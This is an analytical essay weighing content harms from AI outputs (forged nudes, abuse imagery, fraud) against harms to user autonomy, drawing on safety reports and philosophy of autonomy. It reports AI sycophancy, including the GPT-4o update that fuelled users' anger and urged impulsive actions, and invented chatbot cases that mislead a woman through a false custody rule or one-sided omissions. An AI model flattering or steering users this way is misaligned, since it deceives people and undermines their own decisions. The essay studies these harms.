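# Harms from AI systems: the content of outputs and the effects on human autonomy

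## Two places to look for the harm done by an AI system

Artificial intelligence systems such as chatbots, image generators and recommender systems can harm people in two broad ways. Their outputs can do damage through what they show or make possible, as with a forged nude photograph or instructions for a weapon. The systems can also change their users by shifting what they believe or want, taking over their decisions, or becoming something they cannot cope without. Engineers, philosophers and legislators disagree about which of these is the main harm, partly because they mean different things by "main". Four invented cases illustrate the argument.

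In Case A, a university student uploads an ordinary photograph of a classmate to an image generator and gets back a realistic nude. The student shares it with others.

In Case B, a woman deciding whether to leave her partner asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot tells her that a parent who moves out of the family home automatically loses custody of the children. This is false where she lives. She decides to stay with her partner.

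In Case C, the same woman asks the same question, and every sentence of the answer is true. The chatbot mentions what a second household costs, how many couples recover from a bad few years, and the holiday she described fondly last week. It omits the equally true reasons to leave, and she stays.

In Case D, the woman asks the chatbot every evening what to do next, such as whether to answer her partner's message, whether to see her sister, or what to say at dinner. The advice is sensible and she follows it. After some months, she makes such decisions only by asking the chatbot.

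An output is anything an AI system produces for a person or another system, such as a reply, an image, a recommendation or an action like sending an email. Content harm is explained by what a particular output says, shows or enables, whoever suffers it. Influence harm is explained by a system's effect on how a person believes, values, decides or copes.

Case A is an almost pure content harm. Anyone can point to the image that did the damage, and the classmate may never have opened the program. Case D is the opposite. No single evening's log contains anything objectionable, and the harm, if it is one, is to the woman's autonomy, her capacity to govern her life by her own values and reasons. Case B involves both kinds of harm. A fact-checker could strike out the false sentence, but it hurts its reader only because she believes it and bases her decision on it.

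Case C is hard to classify. To call it content harm, we have to treat the whole answer as a single output that misleads by omission. If we call it influence harm instead, we have to explain how the system's choice of what to include differs from the selecting that every human adviser does.

The big catalogues of AI risk don't cleanly separate content from influence either. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 subdomains, including "exposure to toxic content" and "loss of human agency and autonomy". However, it puts forged sexual imagery in the same subdomain as attempts to manipulate someone's beliefs, under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Its entry for false information, which looks like a content problem, explains the danger partly by the loss of autonomy that follows from inaccurate beliefs. Case D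 fits under overreliance or loss of agency. Case C has no obvious place, unless somebody set the chatbot up to push her or one stretches the word "misleading".

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, also covers AI-generated content and human autonomy in separate sections. Neither catalogue ranks the two. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are.

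### What explains the harm, and over how long

A chatbot affects its user only through its outputs, so its outputs cause all the harm it does. This doesn't mean that all the harm should be classed as harm from content, because both definitions depend on what explains a harm. If a man ruins his liver by drinking wine for thirty years, individual glasses cause all the damage, but a doctor would explain it by his years of drinking rather than by any one glass.

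So the dispute is about which facts explain the harm, and those facts may concern one reply, a conversation, months of use or a whole population. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) separate emotional harms into single-turn, multi-turn and long-term. They argue that these differ in kind, since in the longer ones a reviewer may find no single output to flag. One of their examples is a teenager who died by suicide after a recommender system had recommended more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content. This example supports their claim only weakly, because a moderator could have objected to many of those pieces individually. Case D is a clearer example.

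How big a problem looks also depends on whether one counts messages or people. Bengio and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. A tester reading messages at random would need more than 3,000, on average, to find one. The same estimate puts the share of users showing these signs in a given week at 0.15%, or about a million of the 700 million weekly users at the time. Attachment is not yet harm, but a check on single replies would rarely detect it.

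Slow harm is not the same as harm through influence, though. In case B, a single sentence does all the influencing, and some slow harms have little to do with anyone's judgement. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) points to evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm helped to push up rents across the United States. No individual rent need have looked unusual, and tenants lost money without losing touch with their own values. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that safety work focuses on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents, and so tends to miss harm that builds up through repeated use. The paper proposes mechanisms to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful, which seems appropriately cautious.

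### Trained on approval, checked one reply at a time

Chatbot developers first train a model to predict text, then tune it on examples of good answers. Next, they score replies the model writes and adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things that go into the score, including whether the answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

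People often like being agreed with, so a model trained on their approval can learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reserve the word for agreement where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If the woman in case B had brought up the custody rule herself, a chatbot that confirmed it would have been sycophantic only because no such rule exists.

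Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes the tendency worse. Take a question on which the user holds a false belief. Let p be the chance that the model agrees with the user before this stage of training, and let β stand for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. When the push is gentle,

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies).

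Suppose the model initially agrees half the time, β is 1, and agreeing replies score 0.4 higher on average. Agreement then rises by about ten percentage points. If the model had initially agreed only 2% of the time, the rise would be less than one point. A large increase therefore requires both a score that favours agreement and a model that already agreed in some replies but not in others.

Whether people prefer replies that agree with them is less clear than is usually claimed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference in three sets of human judgements. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin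 was often widest where agreeing was the right thing to do. An exception relevant to the woman's case was when users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships. For these claims, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two answers, but slightly negative in a dataset built to sample diverse values across five countries.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. They found that most of the sycophancy was present before the models had learned anything from preferences. Training on preferences raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. User approval is thus one source of sycophancy and perhaps not the largest. However, those models learned from published datasets, whereas the best-known failure involved live votes.

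On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT‑4o model after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training score. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first public explanation, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. According to the company's fuller account, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No pre-release test tracked sycophancy, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before release and treat it as a reason to hold a model back.

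Safety work has long concentrated on individual replies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the traditional approach as preventing harmful outputs, mostly by training models to refuse. Developers also add filters that screen inputs and outputs, and Bengio and colleagues rate these filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced all-or-nothing refusal in GPT‑5 with a graded approach. During training, the reward for each reply to a safety-related prompt is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe reply has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is.

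Under that formula, the reward in case D stays close to 1 from the first evening to the hundredth, because each evening's advice is safe and useful. The helpfulness score gives credit for serving the user's deeper well-being, but a reply can also earn full marks just by doing what the user asked.

### Three meanings of "main harm"

A person who calls one kind of harm the main one may mean that it causes the most deaths, financial loss or misery in total. This is an empirical claim, and the totals are hard to calculate. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth when the experts picked their top three concerns and twentieth when they rated severity. The gap could reflect the survey's design rather than excessive worry about dependence. The severity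 scale covered ten areas of harm, including toxic or malicious content but not autonomy. An expert who expected chatbots to leave millions of people less able to decide for themselves had to count that under human and civil rights or leave it out. Also, everyone answered the question about concerns, while only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues raise both possibilities.

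The total also depends on how the harms are sorted. False information ranked fifth for severity, and case B shows that a small change can move it from one column to the other.

Philosophers are more often looking for the deepest explanation of what is wrong, and the totals are irrelevant to that. One might hold that the invented custody rule wrongs the woman because it takes the decision away from her, and that the false sentence is only the means. Influence would then explain case B better than content does, even if she would have stayed anyway. The same reasoning hardly applies to case A, because the image generator need not have changed any of the classmate's beliefs. The classmate's complaint is that the picture exists and that other people have seen it.

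For a regulator or a tester, the main harm may be the one that is best to target. A rule has to target something that an inspector can find and a company can change. A forged image easily meets both conditions. Months of bedtime advice do not, at least for now. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI, little access to real conversations, and few studies that follow users over time. Even someone who thinks the worst harm lies elsewhere therefore has reason to write rules about outputs, much as a government that wants to protect people's lungs limits exhaust emissions. Rules could also target training, rather than replies or users' states of mind. For example, an auditor could look up how much weight a company gives to thumbs-up votes in training.

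The same person can answer the three questions in three different ways. Imagine an official who believes that weapon instructions could kill more people than dependence on chatbots will ever hurt, but that the deeper wrong in most people's daily dealings with AI is the gradual loss of self-government. She spends her budget on auditing training scores because filters for weapon instructions already get plenty of attention. Her colleague thinks that small distortions of judgement across so many users make up most of the total harm, that influence is bad only because it causes misery, and that only single replies can be tested reliably. Both could call influence the main harm, but she would mean that it is the deeper wrong, and he would mean that it accounts for most of the total harm.

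## Harm from the content of an output

Safety teams mostly check AI systems one reply at a time, partly because single replies are easy to check. There is also a serious argument that content should come first regardless of how easy it is to check. Judging that argument requires a more precise definition of content harm than the rough one, which is harm explained by what a particular output says, shows or enables.

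Two checks help identify harm from the content of an output. The first is whether the harm would have happened without the output, and the second is whether it would have been the same if the output had come from another source. The forged nude in case A passes both. Without the picture the classmate would have no complaint, and the complaint would be the same if someone skilled with photo-editing software had made it. Case D, in which a woman asks a chatbot every evening what to do next, fails the first check because removing any one evening's advice would leave her just as dependent.

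The removal check has a weakness. If the image generator had refused, the student might have got much the same picture from another one, and the classmate would have suffered anyway. Still, the picture that actually went round explains the harm the classmate suffered.

### How an output does its damage

Some outputs harm a person just by existing or being shared. Sexual images of real people are the clearest example. Bengio and colleagues point out that such content can do harm even when everyone can see that it is synthetic, so an "AI-generated" label would do little for the person depicted. Defamatory content, such as a forged video of a politician taking drugs, ruins a reputation only if some viewers at least half believe it, so a label could help in principle. But in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels only raised viewers' accuracy at spotting AI-made videos from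 10.7% to 21.6%.

Other outputs enable crimes such as fraud, breaking into a computer network or making a weapon. A scam email causes harm only when someone uses it, so an explanation of the harm has to include that person's plan as well as the text.

False outputs can also cause harm that nobody intended when somebody relies on them. For example, a chatbot might give a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine, and the parent might measure it out. Bengio and colleagues list misleading advice among the failures that developers can reduce, but not yet enough for many high-stakes uses.

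One output can cause harm in more than one of these ways. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of child sexual exploitation. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases where a child refused to send a nude image and the offender forged one to use as blackmail. The forged image wrongs the child by existing, and the offender also uses it to commit another crime.

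### The argument for putting content first

The case for treating content as the main harm has four premises:

1. Content harms include the gravest and the best-documented harms that AI systems do.
2. Many of the victims are third parties whose beliefs and choices the system never touched.
3. People who misuse an AI system act autonomously, so an account of harm built on autonomy misses the wrong they do.
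4. People can identify a bad output, attribute it to someone and block it.

The premises support different senses of "main". The severity of the harms and the documentation of them are relevant to which harm is larger in total. The points about third parties and misusers concern what the deepest wrong is, and the practical point concerns what a rule should target.

### Gravity and documentation

The clearest figures are for sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in the year before. According to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), the number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Analysts put 65% of those videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with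 43% of the other criminal videos they saw. The charity found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

AI still accounts for a small part of the child sexual abuse material online. The Internet Watch Foundation received 491 reports in 2025 that contained realistic AI-made material (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). That is about one in 635 of the 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds that the charity confirmed that year (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026).

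The American figures show a far larger rise, mostly because of reports about images that no model had made. NCMEC received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data it meant to use for training its models, and those reports were about pictures that might already be in the data. When the half-year count came out, neither the *New York Times* nor NCMEC explained what it covered. A commentator at Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, knew that it didn't necessarily mean AI-made images, but she could only guess what it did mean and was surprised to learn about Amazon. Human reviewers at Amazon later checked the 1,098,047 flagged items and confirmed 4,376 of them as abuse material, so the other 99.6% were false alarms.

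Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain. *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives roughly the same total and warns that these are tips, not separate victims. Users had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material in just over 7,000 of the reports, and had tried to generate it in about 30,000. The largest group, about 145,000, concerned people using AI to engage with or alter existing abuse files. In more than 133,000, AI's role was unclear. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 direct victims identified in 2024 and 2025, which is a more direct count of children harmed than the report totals.

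Harm from fraud is easier to total because it can be measured in money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion reported across all complaints. The true figure is probably higher, since the FBI thinks many victims do not realise AI was involved. But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that the scam would have failed without it.

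Financial loss is also a poor measure of how serious a harm is. The FBI marked 214 of the AI-related complaints as crimes against children, and the reported losses in those complaints totaled $9,866.

The evidence is thinnest for the worst conceivable content harm, a biological weapon built with a model's help. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, highlights another finding from Bengio and colleagues' report, that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential. These findings concern what models and tools could do, but making a weapon also involves practical obstacles. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*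 notes that substantial uncertainty remains about how much the real-world risk has risen.

The phrase "the gravest and best documented" combines two categories of harm. Weapons are among the gravest harms, and fraud is among the best documented. Abuse imagery belongs in both categories, and a defender can fairly say that this is enough to make the premise true. Nobody would want to wait for documented harm from weapons before taking precautions.

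Another problem is that "best documented" partly reflects who is counting. Hotlines and police forces have collected reports of abuse imagery and fraud for decades, but no hotline collects reports from people who have gradually stopped making their own decisions. The counts above also omit false medical advice, which is a content harm. Bengio and colleagues say that even for forged content, most of the evidence comes from incident databases rather than surveys of whole populations. The premise shows that content harms are real and serious, but not that they are larger than harms nobody has counted.

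A further objection is that severity often depends on what people do with an output. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should ask how much more harm a person can do with a model than with ordinary tools, and not just whether the model ever produces dangerous text. A paragraph of textbook microbiology, for example, may look alarming but add nothing to what a library offers. Vaccaro and colleagues also say that testers who try to provoke harmful outputs usually stop once they get one, so nobody finds out whether a user could have acted on it.

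The defender can answer that the definition already covers what an output enables, so a text that enables nothing is not a serious content harm, however alarming it looks. That seems right to me as a matter of definition, but it means that nobody can rank the dangers of crime-enabling outputs by reading the outputs alone. They also need to know who is likely to receive the text and what that person could do without it. This difficulty doesn't apply to the forged nude, because it wrongs its victim without any further step.

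### Victims who never used the system

The classmate in case A can be harmed without ever having used an AI system, and many people are in the same position. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. That is about 350 people, and this counts only those who found out. The victims are overwhelmingly female. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that girls appear in 97% of the illegal AI-made images the charity assessed in 2025.

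Children have also begun to report such pictures themselves. Report Remove, a service that helps British under-18s with sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 of images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

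A theory about what chatbots do to their users' minds will not cover these children. Fraud fits the premise much less well. Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, about 71%, and an investment scam works only if the victim believes in the investment. The scammer is the AI system's user, not the victim, but the system's output still affects the victim's beliefs and choices, as the scammer intended. Defamation is also a mixed case, because the forger tries to change other people's beliefs rather than the victim's.

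A defender can give up fraud as an example and keep the premise, which only says "many". The victims of forged nudes are enough to make it true, and the victims of a weapon would be too. But the defender can't then count fraud losses as evidence for content alone, since most of that money was lost because one person changed another's mind.

### Misusers who know what they want

The student in case A wanted a nude picture of a classmate and used an image generator to make one. Nobody deceived or pressured the student, and the generator made the student's own plan easier to carry out. Anyone who considers only how AI systems affect their users' autonomy will find nothing wrong in this case.

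An obvious objection to this view is that the relevant autonomy is the classmate's. People govern their own lives partly by deciding who sees their bodies, and the student took that decision away from the classmate. The objection is stronger in cases of blackmail, where the offender uses the forged image to control what the child does next.

The defender's best reply is that this usage makes nearly every serious wrong a harm to autonomy. Poisoning a man stops him from governing his life, but that is an odd account of why poisoning him is wrong. The reply works well for weapons but less well for forged nudes, where losing control over one's own body and image is close to the centre of the complaint. Even so, the classmate's loss doesn't come from a system changing how the classmate thinks or decides. The premise therefore holds against the view that influence harm is the main harm, but is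 weaker against a broader appeal to autonomy.

Some misusers are also less self-directed than the student. The IWF has found AI-made abuse images on chatbot services that encourage users to act out abuse scenarios. It also says that AI-made material fuels sexual interest in children and raises the risk of abuse in person. A count of images can't establish that causal claim about offenders. If it is true, some of these systems help create the desire that they then satisfy. A defender can accept all of this, because a child in a forged picture has the same complaint whether or not a chatbot encouraged the offender.

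### Identifying, attributing and blocking

Amazon's million false alarms are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that people can identify bad content. Amazon scanned billions of items, so its filter wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand. Real abuse images were so rare in the data that the false alarms still outnumbered them by about 250 to one. Any filter that looks for something rare in a very large dataset will have the same problem. Throwing away a million harmless pictures probably did Amazon little harm, but NCMEC received 1.1 million reports that contained no information anyone could act on.

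Other mistakes happen because the same content can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. An intimate picture may be harmless if the adult in it chose to make and share it, and a serious wrong if they didn't, but the picture doesn't show whether they consented. A description of a software flaw helps the owner fix it and an intruder exploit it. According to Inside Privacy's summary, restrictions on harmful uses can slow down people who are building tools to find flaws before attackers do. The downside of blocking therefore varies enormously. It is almost nothing for sexual images of children, which have no legitimate users, but large for computer security, where a defender and an attacker may ask the same question in the same words.

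Bengio and colleagues describe tracing AI-made content to the person who created it as challenging, especially when that person used an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. It can also be hard to tell that AI was involved. IWF analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only because they already know the victim it depicts. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the reports had labelled just over 11,000 as AI-made.

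The defender has two good answers. First, a moderator can take down an abuse image without knowing how it was made, and a regulator can often hold the company that runs a generator responsible without finding the user. Second, the premise only has to be true by comparison. We know how badly Amazon's filter did because reviewers could open the files and judge each one. Nobody can do that with a hundred evenings of sensible advice, or with any other series of replies that are harmless individually but harmful together. This is a strong reason to aim rules at content where legitimate users have little to lose, but it isn't evidence of how bad the harms are.

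### The custody rule again

In case B, a chatbot invents a custody rule that leads a woman to stay with her partner. This looks like a content harm, since without that sentence she would have decided on other grounds. But if she had read the same sentence in an anonymous leaflet, she might have checked it. If so, her trust in the chatbot, which is not part of the content, partly explains the harm.

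Neither the falsity of the sentence nor the change in the woman's beliefs is enough on its own to explain the harm. If she were a family lawyer who knew the rule was nonsense, the sentence would still be false, but it would not harm her. If she were not a lawyer and the rule were real where she lives, she would still believe the chatbot and stay, but she would have no complaint, because it would have given her information she needed.

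Which description explains the harm depends on the comparison. The answer's being false explains why it harmed her when a correct one would not have, while her believing it and deciding accordingly explains why it harmed her and not the lawyer. An engineer who has to repair the chatbot cares mostly about the first comparison, and correcting the sentence would fix the problem.

The case of the wrong dose of medicine is simpler. The parent's false belief harms the child only by leading the parent to give that dose, and a nurse who misread a chart would do the same damage. The woman, however, could be harmed only through her own judgement. She made one of the largest decisions of her life with a false idea of her options.

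One more change to the example favours influence as the more general explanation. Suppose the chatbot makes only the true statement that courts often leave children with the parent who stays in the family home. The woman concludes that she will lose her children if she leaves, so she stays. She is as badly off as before, though the answer contains no false statement for a fact-checker to remove. A defender of the content view can fairly reply that an answer is also bad content if it leads a reasonable reader to a false conclusion. But to identify such an answer, a checker has to work out what its readers will come to believe.

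## What autonomy is, and how it can be damaged

Autonomy can be defined as the capacity to govern one's life by one's own values and reasons, but this leaves open what makes a value someone's own. Parents, friends and advertisers shape what everybody wants, so a definition must separate influences that take away self-government from those that merely inform it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers agree on the extreme threats, such as brainwashing and addiction, but disagree about why these stop people from governing themselves.

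Cases C and D are much less extreme. In case C, the chatbot tells the woman only true things but omits the reasons to leave her partner, and she stays. In case D, she asks it every evening what to do next, until that is the only way she makes such decisions. The main accounts of autonomy differ on both cases.

### Endorsing one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will starts from the observation that people have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. In Frankfurt's terms, a person's will is the desire that actually moves them to act, and a second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt writes that a person exercises freedom of the will by "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions" (quoted in Speaks 2009, *Frankfurt's compatibilist theory of free will*). An unwilling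 addict does not do this, because he acts on a craving that he wishes did not move him. Later philosophers turned the idea into an account of autonomy, on which people govern themselves when they endorse what moves them.

The woman in case C passes, because she wants to stay and is glad to act on that wish. If the woman in case D is content, she endorses what she does too, but Frankfurt's example of a willing addict complicates her case. This addict wants his craving to move him, and according to *Frankfurt's Theory* he would do whatever it took to get the craving back if he lost it. Frankfurt thought the addict takes the drug of his own free will, but that his will is not free, because the craving would move him even if he didn't want it to. The woman in case D may likewise follow the chatbot's advice gladly, and not discover that she can't decide for herself until she wants to.

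A more serious problem is that an influence can also change second-order wishes, since someone could brainwash a person into endorsing a motive. Gerald Dworkin therefore proposed two conditions, set out in Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999). Authenticity requires people to identify with their beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. Procedural independence requires that nothing has influenced them in a way that makes this identification alien to them. The verdict on case C then depends on whether a one-sided selection of facts makes the woman's endorsement alien, and the word "alien" doesn't settle that. The general difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is very hard to identify the bad influences without relying on the notion of self-government that one set out to explain.

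Reflection can also be a poor guide to what somebody wants. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue. Jude is still married to someone else, so when he reflects on his feelings he classes them as friendly concern. His jealous fits and cold sweats are better evidence of what he feels. If the woman in case C had badly wanted to leave and had then used the chatbot's sensible considerations to talk herself out of it, her reflective endorsement of staying might be no more reliable than Jude's judgment about his feelings.

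### How a motive came about

John Christman looks at the history of a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman put forward in 1991. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
2. their lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
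3. their self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman later replaced the question about resistance. In the newer version, an autonomous person is competent, which includes being rational, having self-control and having minimally accurate information. They also would not feel deeply alienated from the desire or trait if they reflected on how it came about. Deep alienation means wanting to reject the trait and resist its effects, so mixed feelings don't count. Christman imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because she was kidnapped and tortured, a memory she had suppressed. If learning this would lead her to disown her devotion, she is not autonomous with respect to it. Someone who thinks their upbringing was too strict but accepts how they turned out is not deeply alienated.

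On this account, whether the woman's wish to stay in case C is her own depends on how she would react if she saw everything the chatbot left out. She might say that she would never have stayed, or she might not care. Two women could therefore read the same answer, and only the one who would object to the omissions would have a wish to stay that was not her own.

The woman in case D could reread months of conversations without feeling alienated from anything in them. But Christman also requires that people can change the traits they would reject, and that no disability systematically hampers their decisions. If she has become unable to decide whether to visit her sister, she doesn't meet his conditions for autonomy, however happy she is with the arrangement.

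Mikhail Valdman argues that a desire's origin doesn't matter at all to whether it is autonomous. In his view, a desire is autonomous if and only if the person has deliberately decided that it is worth keeping and acting on. *Autonomy and History* replies that both this requirement and the requirement of a proper origin are too demanding. That seems right, since hardly anyone has deliberately decided to keep loving their brother.

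### Responding to reasons

Someone can endorse their motives and accept how they arose, yet be badly out of touch with the world. Reath (1998) explains in *Autonomy, ethical* that, on one approach, an autonomous person can hold any values they accept on their own. A rival approach requires that they be able to revise their values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones.

The rival condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people govern themselves only if their motives, or the mental processes behind them, respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what they do. A weaker version requires only that people can evaluate and adjust their motives in light of whatever else they believe and want. Someone with many false beliefs could still meet it.

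The encyclopedia's main objection uses Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. He acts against the reasons he really has, yet he is plainly the author of the murder, and would be even if jealousy had made him unable to take in the evidence. By the same reasoning, the woman in case B, who stays with her partner because a chatbot invented a custody rule, is the ill-informed author of her decision. A defender can reply that authorship is only the minimum needed for responsibility, and that a person can be responsible for a choice while governing herself badly.

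In case C, the woman's capacity to respond to reasons is intact. If the chatbot had mentioned the reasons to leave, she would have weighed them. But she decided without weighing them, so whether she decided autonomously depends on whether autonomy requires only the capacity or also its successful use in that decision.

In case D, she acts on good reasons, because the advice is sensible, but the chatbot finds most of them for her. Suppose that one evening it told her, for no good reason, to stop speaking to her sister. She is still responding to reasons herself if she would notice that something was wrong, but to the chatbot if she would simply obey.

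Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, adds that the reasons people act on should cohere with their commitments and life plans. Graff describes Alice, who scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her quiet evenings. Then she sees an advertisement and buys tickets for a band she only vaguely likes. The site's algorithm had learned that users like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs. Graff thinks Alice's decision may no longer really be her own. Case C is harder to fault on this ground, because the woman does care about the holiday the chatbot mentioned.

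### Options, other people and power

Joseph Raz includes a person's circumstances in his definition of autonomy. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which for Raz means freedom from coercion and manipulation. One of Raz's examples is a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. Nobody coerces him and his mind works well, but he can only make choices like whether to eat now or a little later.

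The woman in case C can still leave, but that option may not be much use to her when nobody mentions it. Whether she is independent depends on whether telling selected truths can be manipulation, which is disputed. In case D, she keeps her options but becomes less able to choose among them, so Raz's conditions support different conclusions about her autonomy.

Relational accounts hold that autonomy depends on a person's dealings with others. In one version, people can take away someone's autonomy by destroying the self-respect or self-trust she needs to form her own views. Paul Benson's example is a woman whose trusted husband and doctor persuade her, in good faith, that she is mentally ill. She can still reason and endorse her conclusions, but she no longer thinks she is fit to judge. A single slanted answer, as in case C, probably doesn't damage self-trust. Whether case D involves such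 damage depends on why the woman asks. She may find it convenient, or she may have stopped believing that she can decide properly, and the chat log could look the same either way.

Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, worries about nearly the opposite habit, giving a chatbot orders. Rini follows Immanuel Kant in understanding autonomy as governing one's choices by reasons, and adds that people do this only in dealings with others who can make demands on them. On this account, a chatbot designed never to defy its users lets them act like petty dictators, which gradually weakens their self-control. The woman in case D takes instructions rather than giving them, but she also gets little practice in justifying herself to someone who can make demands on her.

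Philip Pettit's theory often enters the same debate, although it is a theory of freedom, not of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* draws the usual distinction between freedom, which is the ability to act without constraint, and autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the action are independent and authentic. The concern with power is much older than Pettit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked how people could be morally free while depending on others who might dominate them.

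For Pettit, people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. The slave of a kindly master is unfree because the master could stop being kind at any moment. In case D, if the company behind the chatbot can change the advice overnight, without her knowledge or any outside check, she is under its power however good the advice has been. The same applies in case C, and would even if the answer had been perfectly balanced.

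A critic could question whether slanted advice is interference, and point out that the woman can switch to another chatbot. Non-domination also differs from autonomy in practice. If she ran a model on her own computer that nobody else could alter, she would be just as dependent on it, but nobody would have power over her.

### Four hard cases

A driver who used to cross her city by map and memory can no longer do so after ten years of satellite navigation. On most of the accounts, little is wrong as long as the device works, since she chooses where to go and is glad to be rid of the map. A person can also lack autonomy in one area and still be autonomous in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, some of whom can't control their smoking. The driver has lost one skill, which served ends she still sets herself. The woman in case D is worse off,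 because deciding whether to see her sister is partly deciding what sort of life she wants.

Means and ends can't always be separated, since people sometimes find a favourite street by getting lost. A skill can also become harder to keep when everybody else gives it up. If enough drivers rely on navigation apps, shops stop selling maps and the city stops replacing road signs, so a driver could no longer choose to find her own way. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that a setting which supports autonomy has a conservative side, in tension with eagerly welcoming new technology. Pettit would worry that the mapping company could quietly send drivers past shops that pay it.

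It is hard to believe that a heart patient loses autonomy by taking tablets on her cardiologist's advice, even if she has no idea how they work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent who follows someone's advice still relies on her own judgement that she should follow it. The patient may be unable to assess the chemistry, but she would reconsider if the tablets made her faint or another doctor disagreed. The cardiologist also advises only on her heart and needs her consent.

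The woman in case D also uses her own judgement each evening when she decides to follow the advice. But she trusts the chatbot about most of her private life, where she has most of the evidence and the chatbot has only what she types.

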